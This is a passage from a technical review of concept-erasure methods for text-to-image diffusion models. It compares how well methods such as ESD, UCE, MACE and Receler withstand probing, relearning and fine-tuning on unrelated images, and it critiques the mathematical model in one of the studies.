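They probed each erased model with textual inversion, an automated search for adversarial prompts, diffusion completion and added noise. In diffusion completion, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finishes the picture. The noise probe adds random noise after each step, so that the model explores a wider range of possible images and may produce the concept. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier found the erased concept, with accuracy on unrelated concepts in the last column.

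| Method | Concept's name (%) | Textual inversion (%) | Completion after 5 steps (%) | Completion after 10 steps (%) | Noise probe (%) | Unrelated concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
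| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The methods barely differ in the first column but differ by a factor of a hundred in the next. UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u fit the avoidance account, since the concept returns under every kind of probe in the table. Gradient ascent fits removal best. The task vector and STEREO are in between. STEREO withstands textual inversion, but the concept returns in a fifth of the pictures when the original model runs the first ten steps. RECE resisted the adversarial prompts fairly well (7.2%), but its results in the table are much like UCE's. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

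Inpainting, in which the model fills in a masked part of a picture, separates the methods less clearly. After erasure with the task vector, the model still filled in recognisable parts of *The Starry Night*. By CLIP score inside the mask, ESD-u (23.9) resisted inpainting slightly better than gradient ascent (24.8), the reverse of what the two accounts would suggest.

Lu and colleagues also looked at what the model generates in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger. Models erased with gradient ascent or the task vector tended to produce one consistent substitute, while the ESD models produced a variety of images, much as a model does without a prompt. The conference version of the paper adds a probe in which a small classifier steers each denoising step towards the concept. This probe recovered traces of the concept even from models that had resisted the other probes, so a row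 of low numbers in the table doesn't mean that the concept is gone.

These experiments compare erased models with the original model, not with one that never learned the concept. The missing comparison matters most for completion, because after the original model has worked on a picture for ten steps, it may already contain the outline of a church, which any competent model might finish. The gradient ascent result partly eases this concern, since the same head start led to the concept only 3.2% of the time. But gradient ascent also left the model much worse at unrelated concepts, so some of its resistance could be general damage. For textual inversion, the art-free model is a rough control. Textual inversion failed on styles that model had never learned, so the 71.2% for UCE is fairly good evidence that the concepts were still in the weights.

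The probes don't measure relearning, so it remains a prediction that models relearn a concept slowly when it has been removed rather than avoided. ESD and UCE fit this prediction, since both seem to make the model avoid the concept and both allow it to be relearned quickly. But in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report contrary evidence from small models, where a method based on gradient ascent was the easiest of three to reverse by further training. Making a concept very unlikely may therefore leave the weights close to where they were.

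### Choices that change the savings

Even with a good control, the savings figure would depend on the test setup. Training on pictures made by the original model, as in Li and colleagues' Van Gogh test, favours the erased model. The original weights already fit such pictures very closely, so training on them pulls the erased weights back towards the original ones. The never-trained model gets no comparable help. Using photographs or scans of real paintings would make the comparison fairer.

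The threshold can matter just as much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an erased model draws a recognisable golf ball in 30% of its images after 20 steps and in 75% after 180, while the never-trained model needs 200 and 240 steps. The savings are 0.9 at the lower threshold and 0.25 at the higher one. Both figures are correct, because the erased model regains a rough ability to draw golf balls almost at once but needs many more steps to draw them well. Reporting the whole learning curve avoids having to choose a single threshold.

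A high learning rate may carry both models past the threshold before the first measurement, so the savings look like zero. A very low one may leave the never-trained model short of the threshold when the run ends, so the savings can't be calculated. The optimizer, the rule that turns the loss into weight changes, also affects the result. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes an erasure method meant to slow relearning and bases its theory on plain gradient descent. In its Stable Diffusion tests, which relearned concepts with Adam, a widely used optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, the method was about as easy to reverse as existing ones. This result is the relevant one for an open model because most users will train with Adam or something like it.

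The choice of weights to train can favour some erasure methods over others. UCE changes only the key and value matrices in cross-attention, so a LoRA on those matrices can cancel the edit directly. The same LoRA doesn't change the text encoder, where AdvUnlearn makes its edit. Training the control in the same way isn't always fair either. Ren and colleagues got better results from the art-free model with LoRAs in only part of the U-Net, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 did worse with that restriction, so they trained LoRAs throughout its U-Net. A researcher has to decide whether to use the same settings for every model or the ones that suit each model.

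Finally, the result can depend on whether the test uses the erased phrase or a new word. UCE might redirect "golf ball" to "ball" while leaving the U-Net's ability to draw golf balls mostly intact. A new word doesn't go through that redirection, so a DreamBooth run that uses one could show high savings. Training the same checkpoint on the old phrase would first have to overcome the redirection, which the never-trained model doesn't have, so savings could be low or even negative. The new word therefore better tests whether the model can still draw golf balls, while the old phrase better tests whether the edit holds.

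## When ordinary fine-tuning brings an erased concept back

Resurgence is easier to interpret than relearning because the training pictures aren't meant to show the erased concept. If someone erases golf balls from a model, fine-tunes it on pictures of golf clubs and tennis balls, and finds that it draws golf balls again, those pictures can't have taught it what golf balls look like unless some appeared in the background. Most of what comes back must already have been in the weights.

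Research on image classifiers includes a control that is missing for image generators, a model retrained from scratch without the unlearned data. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made classifiers unlearn some of their training images and then fine-tuned them only on the others. Accuracy on the unlearned images jumped from about 50% to nearly 100%, but there was no such jump in the retrained model.

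Resurgence can also affect people who have no interest in the erased concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues first described it for text-to-image models in October 2024. Two months later, *Safety Alignment Backfires* reported it in cases where neither the company nor the user meant to bypass the safeguards. George, Dasaraju and colleagues published a third study, *The Illusion of Unlearning*, in June 2025.

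### Seven erasure methods and four kinds of concept

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, MACE, SalUn, SDD, Scissorhands (SHS) and EraseDiff. SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name as if there were no prompt. Scissorhands finds the weights that matter most for the concept and retrains them. EraseDiff uses a two-level optimization to balance forgetting the concept against keeping everything else.

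In the object test, they erased automobiles, ships and birds together. They then fine-tuned each erased model on five pictures each of eight other things, including trout, bees, roses, lobsters and oak trees. Training ran for 1,000 steps, so it repeated each of the 40 pictures many times. They then prompted for the erased objects and their synonyms and used CLIP to check whether the objects appeared.

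The other three tests followed the same plan. After erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. After erasing Iron Man, they used pictures of other fictional characters, such as Gandalf and SpongeBob. After erasing violence, hate, self-harm and harassment, they used material that a classifier had rated harmless. Most runs trained a LoRA. With UCE, a LoRA brought nothing back, so they ran a harder test and fine-tuned all of the model's weights.

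The table gives the share of images that showed the erased concept before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | 100 celebrities (%) | Three objects (%) | Iron Man (%) | Unsafe content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 0.0 → 13.3 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
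| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 | 0.0 → 10.0 | not scored |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

EraseDiff's object result is the most striking because the erasure had worked almost perfectly, and fine-tuning on 40 pictures of fish, flowers and the like reversed it. ESD's celebrity result is also close to a full reversal, since the same detector recognised 96.48% of people in the original model's pictures in a similar test by the MACE team.

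Some of the other rises are weaker evidence that fine-tuning brings a concept back, because the erasure hadn't worked well to begin with. SalUn's model still drew the three objects in 83.1% of images before fine-tuning, with a spread of 53 points between runs, so a rise to 91.3% hardly counts as a return. UCE's erasure of unsafe content was also weak, with about two thirds of the images still unsafe before any fine-tuning.

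In Suriyakumar and colleagues' table, MACE shows a clear resurgence only on celebrities, although they report a modest degree of resurgence in all four tasks. On objects, its score falls from 4.5% to 3.3%. On Iron Man and unsafe content, it rises by less than the combined spread of the two measurements. They also report a small amount of resurgence for UCE on celebrities and objects, where the changes are 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points. The change on objects is well within the spread of 2 points.

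The scores in the Iron Man column also need some caution, because they are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each rests on only about 30 yes-or-no judgements. EraseDiff's 36.7% probably shows that the concept did return, but the 10% scores for ESD, SDD and SalUn could rest on just three positive judgements each.

UCE did best in this comparison, although the table has no scores for the concepts the models were meant to keep. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they focused on cases where the models stayed useful after erasure, so general damage to the model is a less likely explanation for UCE's low scores. They suggest that UCE's erasure survives fine-tuning because the method maps a name directly onto something broader, such as "a person".

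Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave similar results for the three methods tested on it. Fine-tuning raised recognition of erased celebrities from 29.1% to 92.9% in the model erased with ESD and from 80.4% to 93.4% with SDD, but only from 0.2% to 0.4% with UCE. Iron Man didn't return at all after erasure with ESD or UCE. Objects weren't tested on this model.

### Less training and more erased concepts

An ordinary user might train for far fewer than 1,000 steps. Suriyakumar and colleagues varied the number of steps and pictures used to fine-tune a model after MACE had erased ten celebrities from it. Recognition reached 12% after only 20 steps on 250 pictures, and 16% after 1,000 steps on only 50 pictures. It rose with more steps and with more pictures. MACE is in the middle of the table, and the effect might well appear sooner with ESD.

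They also tested whether erasing more concepts at once weakens the erasure, using one (ships), three and five objects, and up to 100 celebrities. Resurgence increased sharply with the number of erased concepts for ESD but not for the other six methods. A developer with many names to remove therefore has a particular reason to avoid ESD, though the other methods' stability doesn't help much in cases where the concept comes back almost completely regardless of how many are erased.

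### Erased objects that nobody asked for

Suriyakumar and colleagues also found erased objects in pictures made from prompts for something else. For example, they used MACE to erase five objects, including automobiles, and then fine-tuned the model on other objects. The fine-tuned model drew an automobile for the prompt "a photo of an airplane". They call this incidental concept resurgence. It is worrying because users could see the erased concept without ever mentioning it.

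Fine-tuning rarely made erased objects appear when the prompt asked for a retained object. A test with about 2,000 such prompts counted the images in which an erased object appeared after fine-tuning but not before. The highest rate was 0.77%, or about 15 images, for SDD with five objects erased. MACE reached 0.40% and UCE 0.37%, while ESD averaged less than one image. SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff had none, although all three produced the erased objects in more than 90% of images when prompted for them.

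Rates this low need a baseline, because the original model may sometimes put a car next to an airplane and CLIP may sometimes mistake one object for another. Suriyakumar and colleagues compare the model before and after fine-tuning, but they don't give the original model's rate or count the images that changed in the opposite direction. The airplane example shows that the effect exists, but the table isn't enough to determine how much of it fine-tuning caused.

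### The revival point

George and colleagues measure how much fine-tuning it takes for a concept to return. Their experiment on golf balls goes like this:

1. They erase golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, lists ten related concepts in five levels of decreasing similarity. For golf balls these are golf club, golf tee, driving range, miniature golf, tennis ball, baseball glove, soccer ball, frisbee, yoga mat and piano keyboard.
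3. GPT-4o writes 50 prompts for each concept without mentioning golf balls, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium turns them into pictures.
4. Since a picture of a golf tee could easily have a ball on it, they use negative prompts (text telling the generator what to leave out) for the closest concepts. A classifier then removes any picture in which it still finds a golf ball.
5. They fine-tune the erased model on one concept at a time, with eight passes over each set of 50 pictures.
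6. They generate 100 pictures from 20 golf ball prompts and score them.

Using a different generator for the training pictures is a good choice, because pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself would make the erased concept more likely to return, whatever they showed. Suriyakumar and colleagues also trained on generated pictures but don't name the generator, so pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may account for part of their effect.

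The revival point is the number of concepts the model has been through when two conditions first hold together. The CLIP score must come within 0.02 of the original model's, and a classifier trained for this one concept must find it in at least 30% of the pictures:

$$k^* = \min\{\,k : \text{CLIP}_k \ge \text{CLIP}_{\text{original}} - 0.02 \ \text{ and } \ \text{accuracy}_k \ge 0.30\,\}$$

A revival point of 4 means the concept came back after training on four other concepts, or 200 pictures. Zero means the model already met both conditions before any fine-tuning. The table lists the results from *The Illusion of Unlearning* for golf balls and Van Gogh's style. The classifier recognised each in 98% of the original model's pictures.

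| Method | Golf ball, before → after ten concepts (%) | Revival point | Van Gogh, before → after ten concepts (%) | Revival point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0 → 54 | 4 | 8 → 44 | 5 |
| SalUn | 0 → 46 | 3 | 15 → 70 | 1 |
| EraseDiff | not tested | – | 13 → 60 | 1 |
| UCE | 1 → 11 | none | 31 → 53 | 0 |
| SPM | 29 → 53 | 0 | 73 → 75 | 0 |
| Concept ablation | 63 → 96 | 0 | 96 → 94 | 0 |
| MACE | 0 → 15 | none | not tested | – |
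| Receler | 0 → 4 | none | 0 → 13 | none |

Concept ablation trains the model to respond to the concept's prompt as it would to a more general one. George and colleagues also chose a general substitute, "outdoor activity", when erasing golf balls with UCE, MACE and SPM.

ESD-u and SalUn show clear resurgence. Both had removed golf balls completely, but drew them in about half of the pictures by the end of fine-tuning. For ESD-u, that is more than the 33.75% Liu and Zhang got from 500 steps of DreamBooth on actual golf balls. The comparison is loose, because George and colleagues' classifier only separated golf balls from other things, while Liu and Zhang's chose among a thousand classes. Still, training on golf equipment seems to have much of the effect of training on golf balls.

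Results for other concepts vary widely. After ESD, dogs came back after two concepts and their recognition rate reached 100% by the tenth, while Pikachu came back after eight concepts and reached 39%. For three erased celebrities, average recognition rose from 6% to 54% after ESD, compared with 77% in the original model.

### Erasure that failed before fine-tuning

A revival point of zero means the concept was still present before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not bring it back. Van Gogh's style was recognisable at that stage in 31% of the UCE model's pictures and 73% of the SPM model's. Concept ablation had no visible effect on the style. Because the original erasure failed in these cases, they don't show how stable a successful one would have been.

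SPM's result for golf balls is borderline. The classifier initially found golf balls in 29% of the pictures, one point below the threshold, but the table still gives a revival point of zero, which counts the erasure as an initial failure. This hides a later rise of 36 points, to 65% after four concepts, which is as large as any rise in SalUn's run by that stage.

Style and object results also shouldn't be combined. UCE and SPM failed to erase cartoon style, Picasso and Van Gogh even before fine-tuning. But UCE had almost completely removed golf balls, dogs and Pikachu, and none of them returned after fine-tuning. An average of UCE's revival points across styles and objects would describe neither result accurately.

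### Returns that the double threshold misses

Requiring both conditions prevents some false positives. The classifier may label any small white sphere a golf ball, and the CLIP score may be high because the grass and sky fit the prompt. But the model counts as not revived if either number stays low, and this can happen even when the concept has returned in many pictures.

The classifier found nudity in 95% of the original model's pictures, 0% after Receler's erasure, and 61% after the erased model was fine-tuned on ten other concepts. The table still lists Receler as not revived because the CLIP score rose only to 0.28, below the 0.30 threshold. MACE's nudity rate rose from 16% to 70%, and the table lists it as not revived too.

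A low CLIP score might mean that the classifier is wrong about these pictures. It might also mean that the content is there but the rest of the picture fits the prompt badly, which seems quite likely for a model that has had a concept erased and then been fine-tuned on small sets of pictures. A developer who removed nudity for safety reasons would care about the content even if the picture fits the prompt badly, so the classifier's result is the better measure, ideally with people checking a sample.

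The 30% threshold hides smaller returns in the same way. After Receler had erased dogs, fine-tuning raised the share of images showing them from 0% to 22%. For Pikachu, erased with MACE, the share rose from 3% to 24%. At those rates, a user who generates a hundred pictures would see the erased concept in about 20 of them.

The revival point also marks only the first time a model meets both conditions. ESD-u's model met both for Van Gogh at the fifth concept, but by the tenth its CLIP score had fallen to 0.32, just below the required 0.33. Anyone who tested only the finished model would have counted the erasure as intact, even though the style was recognisable in 44% of the pictures.

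### A second run of the golf ball test

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a baseline for their own remedy. They used the same two conditions, ten stages of fine-tuning and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Their results differ from the first study's in several places.

| Method and concept | George and colleagues: before (%) | Revival point | Aladawi and colleagues: before (%) | Revival point |
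|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, golf ball | 0 | 4 | about 5 | 1 |
| ESD-u, Van Gogh | 8 | 5 | about 5 | 6 |
| UCE, golf ball | 1 | none | 80 | failed at the start |
| UCE, Van Gogh | 31 | 0 | 11 | none |
| Receler, golf ball | 0 | none | about 5 | none |
| Receler, Van Gogh | 0 | none | 0 | none |

In the second run, the golf ball returned to the ESD-u model after fine-tuning on one concept and 50 pictures. Recognition later peaked at 75%. Aladawi and colleagues explain the gap between the golf ball and Van Gogh by arguing that a network stores objects more compactly than styles, so fewer weights have to change. The first study gives this idea little support because its revival points for the same two concepts were close, at 4 and 5.

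The two teams got opposite results with UCE: the first erased golf balls but not Van Gogh, and the second did the reverse. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that the settings and the format of the text embeddings explain the difference. The choice of substitute could also matter, since "outdoor activity" is far in meaning from "golf ball" and a closer substitute might leave more of the ball visible. Liu and Zhang's UCE model also produced golf balls, in 68.5% of its pictures, so the first team's clean erasure is the exception.

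UCE therefore holds up well against fine-tuning when its edit works, but whether it works seems to depend on details that differ between teams. Receler is the only method that both teams found stable on both concepts, though its golf ball figure rose to 20% in the second run.

The second run also includes ESD-x, the variant that edits only cross-attention. Van Gogh's style didn't return to that model, but the golf ball returned after four concepts.

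### How unrelated the training data is

George and colleagues write in their abstract that concepts return even when people fine-tune with "general or unrelated prompts", and Suriyakumar and colleagues write of "seemingly unrelated images", but golf tees don't fit either description well.

The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* gives two conflicting orders for the ten concepts, by increasing similarity to the golf ball in one passage and by increasing distance from it in another. If the nearest came first, as Aladawi and colleagues understand it, the ESD-u model had probably been fine-tuned on golf clubs, golf tees, driving ranges and miniature golf by the time the golf ball returned. If the farthest came first, it had been fine-tuned on things like piano keyboards and yoga mats, and the golf ball's return would be much more surprising. The nearest-first reading fits most of the text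 better.

Screening the training pictures is less convincing for styles than for objects. A classifier can remove pictures of a golf tee with a ball on it, but the concepts related to Van Gogh include Impressionism, Neo-Impressionism and Expressionism, and pictures in those styles can show broken brushstrokes and strong colour without the classifier labelling them as Van Gogh. The model may therefore be learning part of the style afresh, so the return of Van Gogh's style is weaker evidence that the model retained the erased concept than the return of golf balls is.

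Of the tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues, the celebrity test has the closest match between training and testing, since both use faces. The concepts in the object test are less related, since a trout has little in common with a ship, but the training prompts and the main test prompts still share the form "a photo of the [object]". Harmless training may undo an erasure through such shared features, and the same paper uses a simplified linear model to make a related argument about overlap.

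A golf club that wants pictures for its brochure would fine-tune on exactly this material, so the training wouldn't look suspicious. But both studies used training data selected for its relation to the erased concept, so their results don't show whether unrelated training, such as fine-tuning on teapots, would also bring back an erased golf ball.

### Photographs, X-rays and cartoons on newer models

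Two 2025 studies come closer to that situation and include newer models. Both deal mainly with unsafe content, and neither measures revival points.

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) object in *SPQR* that choosing the fine-tuning data in George and colleagues' test requires knowing what was erased. They instead fine-tune on general captioned photographs, on pictures with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, and on artistic images or medical ones such as brain scans. They test eleven erasure and safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, four on SDXL (a larger model from 2023) and two on Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoising network is a transformer.

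Their robustness score is meant to capture the change in the percentage of harmful pictures, $\Delta_h$:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta_h}}$$

By this formula, 0.5 means no change and lower scores mean more harmful pictures. A rise of only two percentage points lowers the score to 0.12, so a very low score can reflect a small rise.

Not all the published scores fit the formula. SalUn's model produced harmful pictures only 0.2% of the time before fine-tuning. Even if that rate fell to zero, the score could be at most 0.55, yet its published score after LoRA training is 1.000. The scores probably come from a different version of the formula, so it isn't safe to convert them back into percentages, but they are still useful for comparing methods.

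| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.861 | 0.850 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.603 | 0.559 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.611 | not tested |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.179 | not tested |

These scores are for full fine-tuning on general photographs. The methods rank in almost the same order across models, and UCE does much better than ESD on each one, as it did in Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests. AdvUnlearn does worst, although it was the only method that largely withstood the Van Gogh LoRA in Li and colleagues' relearning test. Resistance to one kind of training on one kind of concept evidently doesn't carry over to others.

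AdvUnlearn scored only 0.289 after fine-tuning on medical images, even though they are unrelated to violence or nudity. ESD scored 0.697, slightly better than after general photographs. ESD scored much lower after fine-tuning with captions in other languages, averaging 0.291 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.321 on SDXL and 0.300 on Stable Diffusion 3. The language of the captions may therefore matter more than the subject of the pictures, at least for ESD.

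For most methods, LoRA training damaged the erasure less than full fine-tuning did. ESD, for instance, scored 0.950 after LoRA training. But in tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues, LoRA training almost entirely reversed ESD's erasure of objects. They trained on other objects with similar prompts, while Alam and colleagues trained on general photographs and scored a different kind of concept. Either difference could explain why the results disagree.

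*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned edited models on 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the Naruto comics, or with DreamBooth on subjects such as backpacks and dogs. One edit used UCE to reduce gender stereotypes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which isn't erasure but changes the same weights as erasure with UCE. The edit lowered the bias score for "CEO" from 0.88 to 0.50, and full fine-tuning raised it to 0.70. The average over six professions fell from 0.77 to 0.55, then rose to 0.61, so about a quarter of the correction was lost. Edits made with ReFACT, which changes the text encoder, lost more of their effect.

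They also used UCE to erase unsafe content from FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX, and had people rate pictures from 50 prompts. The raters judged 43 pictures safe before fine-tuning. Afterwards, 12 labels had changed, but the number of safe pictures had fallen by only three. Any change to the weights alters the pictures somewhat, so a few labels would flip anyway. He and colleagues conclude that edits generally fail to persist through fine-tuning, which is too strong for this result because a loss of three safe pictures out of 43 could easily be chance.

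Alam and colleagues also report failures on FLUX. But neither study erased a harmless object from a newer model and then fine-tuned that model on other things, so the golf ball that returned after fine-tuning on 50 pictures still has no counterpart on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.

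## Why fine-tuning on other images can undo erasure

If a model can draw golf balls again after training on pictures of golf clubs and tennis balls, the erasure must have left some of that ability in the weights, and the new training must have pushed the weights back towards using it. Earlier tests give good evidence that some of the ability remains. The push is harder to explain, because the new training doesn't reward the model for drawing golf balls. Suriyakumar and colleagues try to derive the push mathematically and test whether it depends on which weights the developer edits and which ones the user later trains.

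### A linear model of erasure and fine-tuning

Their model replaces the whole U-Net with one matrix $W$ and has no prompts. An image is a vector $x_0$ of $d$ numbers, and training mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and is smallest at the noisiest steps. The model predicts the noise as $Wx_t$, with the usual squared-error loss:

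$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|Wx_t - \epsilon\|^2$$

A concept is a set of directions in image space, called the erased subspace $\mathcal{C}$. If each image had only two numbers, and the first measured how much golf ball is in the picture, $\mathcal{C}$ would be the first axis. The matrix $P_\mathcal{C}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in $\mathcal{C}$. Erasure means $P_\mathcal{C}W = 0$, so the predicted noise has no component in the golf ball direction.

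Fine-tuning has its own set of directions, the subspace $\mathcal{S}$, with projection $P_\mathcal{S}$. The overlap between the two is

$$\gamma = \lambda_{\min}(P_\mathcal{S}P_\mathcal{C}P_\mathcal{S})$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. If $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ are each a single line, $\gamma$ is meant to be the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same line and 0 for lines at right angles.

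The first bound concerns the gradient, which tells the training program how to change $W$. It gives a minimum size for the part of the gradient that lies in the erased subspace:

$$\|P_\mathcal{C}\nabla L\| \ge 2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\alpha)}$$

The second bound turns this into a minimum change in the weights, $\Delta W$:

$$\|P_\mathcal{C}\Delta W\| \ge \frac{\|P_\mathcal{C}\nabla L\|}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)}$$

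Here $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning data in any direction within $\mathcal{C}$.

If $\gamma = 0.01$, which corresponds to two lines about 84 degrees apart, and $\alpha = 0.5$, the gradient bound is 2 × 0.1 × 0.707 = 0.141. The update bound is then 0.141/0.6 = 0.236 if the fine-tuning data have a variance of 0.2 in the golf ball direction, and 0.141/1.5 = 0.094 if the variance is 2. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the subspaces overlap at all, and that small gradients can cause disproportionately large changes where the data vary little.

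### The overlap does no work

The gradient in this model can be calculated exactly. For data centred on zero with covariance $\Sigma$, it is

$$\nabla L = 2W\big(\alpha\Sigma + (1-\alpha)I\big) - 2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,I$$

The fine-tuning pictures enter only through $\Sigma$, which is multiplied by $W$. Since erasure made $W$ zero on $\mathcal{C}$, projecting onto $\mathcal{C}$ removes that term:

$$P_\mathcal{C}\nabla L = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,P_\mathcal{C}$$

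The gradient in the erased subspace is therefore the same whether the pictures show golf tees, yoga mats or nothing. In the example its size is 1.414, ten times the bound. If $\gamma$ were zero, the bound would be zero but the gradient would still be 1.414. The first bound is true, but including the overlap only makes it looser.

The push comes from random noise, which has a component in every direction. An erased model predicts no noise in the golf ball direction, and training corrects that error whatever the pictures show. A lemma in the paper's appendix contains the same calculation for a single direction, but the proof then multiplies the result by $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

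The definition of $\gamma$ is also a problem. The matrix $P_\mathcal{S}P_\mathcal{C}P_\mathcal{S}$ sends every vector perpendicular to $\mathcal{S}$ to zero, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero unless $\mathcal{S}$ is the whole space. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the whole space, the matrix is $P_\mathcal{C}$, whose smallest eigenvalue is zero unless $\mathcal{C}$ is the whole space too. Taken literally, the bound almost always guarantees only that the gradient is at least zero.

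Getting $\gamma = 0.01$ requires counting only vectors inside $\mathcal{S}$. Even then, $\gamma$ is zero if $\mathcal{S}$ contains any direction at right angles to $\mathcal{C}$, which it must when $\mathcal{S}$ has more dimensions than $\mathcal{C}$. With a varied set of photographs, $\mathcal{S}$ probably would have more dimensions.

This repair also breaks the proof. One lemma splits a matrix into a part in $\mathcal{S}$ and a remainder, projects both onto $\mathcal{C}$, and adds their sizes, even though the two projections can cancel. For example, a matrix whose columns are all at right angles to $\mathcal{C}$ projects to zero, but with the repaired $\gamma$, the lemma can require a positive result. A later step treats a projection onto $\mathcal{S}$ as at least as large as the original matrix, but projecting never makes a matrix larger. The gradient bound still holds because the exact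 formula implies it.

The update bound is weaker still. The appendix proves a bound only half as large, and only for the step size that reduces the loss most along the gradient. The lemma states the bound for "any update" in $\mathcal{C}$, which can't be right, since an update of zero would violate it. A short run with a low learning rate can also move the weights by less than the bound. The table compares the stated values with exact ones for a single erased direction.

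| Quantity | Variance 0.2 | Variance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, stated bound | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Gradient, exact | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Update, bound in the main text | 0.236 | 0.094 |
| Update, bound in the appendix | 0.118 | 0.047 |
| Change that minimizes the loss, exact | 1.179 | 0.471 |

### Weights that move without bringing the concept back

A larger weight in the golf ball direction doesn't mean more golf balls. After enough training, the weight in that direction settles at

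$$w^* = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ and a variance of 2, the fine-tuned model removes a third of the component in the golf ball direction as noise. It removes 83% at a variance of 0.2 and all of it at zero, when the new pictures contain no golf balls. The weight therefore moves furthest in this last case, and the change looks more like finishing the erasure than undoing it.

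The erased model also behaves oddly, because with zero weight in a direction it predicts no noise in that direction, and so leaves random noise in the picture instead of producing an image without golf balls.

Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, study linear models that predict the clean image instead of the noise. In that form a zero weight does mean that nothing appears. With $\sigma$ as the noise level, the best matrix for centred data is

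$$W^* = \Sigma(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$$

In Suriyakumar and colleagues' gradient formula, the push into an erased subspace $\mathcal{C}$ is $-2P_\mathcal{C}\Sigma$. This term depends on the fine-tuning pictures and vanishes if they have no variation in $\mathcal{C}$, so overlap matters in the way they intended. But $W^*$ depends only on the fine-tuning data, so anything that comes back has been learned from the new pictures. This is ordinary learning, which doesn't explain how a concept returns when the new pictures don't show it.

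The claim that this is "inevitable" also depends on the choice of model. In Wang and Pehlevan's solution for a symmetric two-layer linear network, a direction that starts at exactly zero stays at zero forever, even if the training data contain it.

In Wang and Pehlevan's one-layer model, a direction with a tenth of the variance takes roughly ten times as long to learn. A short fine-tuning run may therefore end before completing the larger update that Suriyakumar and colleagues' model predicts for low-variance directions. It is uncertain whether either pattern holds in Stable Diffusion, because Wang and Pehlevan also found that convolutional U-Nets learned many directions almost at once.

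The linear model cannot store a concept that is disconnected from its name, because a single matrix either responds to the golf ball direction or doesn't. In Stable Diffusion, some weights can link the words "golf ball" to a picture while others hold the ability to draw it, so an erasure can break the link and leave that ability intact.

Another version of the same paper includes a toy model in which erased content does return. Each image is a single number. The original data are centred on −2, the fine-tuning data are centred on −1, and the concept is the interval between those two values. Suriyakumar and colleagues train a small diffusion model on the original data with that interval removed. The model still assigns a little probability to the interval, and fine-tuning increases that probability even though they also remove the interval from the fine-tuning data. They suggest that diffusion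 models tend to learn smooth distributions and so fill gaps between neighbouring examples.

This is a plausible explanation of how images of golf clubs and tennis balls might help a model produce something like a golf ball. But the toy model was never trained on the concept, so it had nothing to recover. When Siddiqui and colleagues retrained image classifiers without the unlearned data, fine-tuning produced no comparable jump, which suggests that gap-filling explains at most part of why erased concepts return.

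### Which weights the developer edits and the user trains

A simpler idea is that erasure lasts if later training does not change the edited weights. UCE edits only the cross-attention weights, so after a LoRA had brought nothing back, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained either those weights alone or all the weights. They did this in models from which UCE had erased 5, 10 or 100 celebrities. The table gives the share of images in which the detector recognised an erased person.

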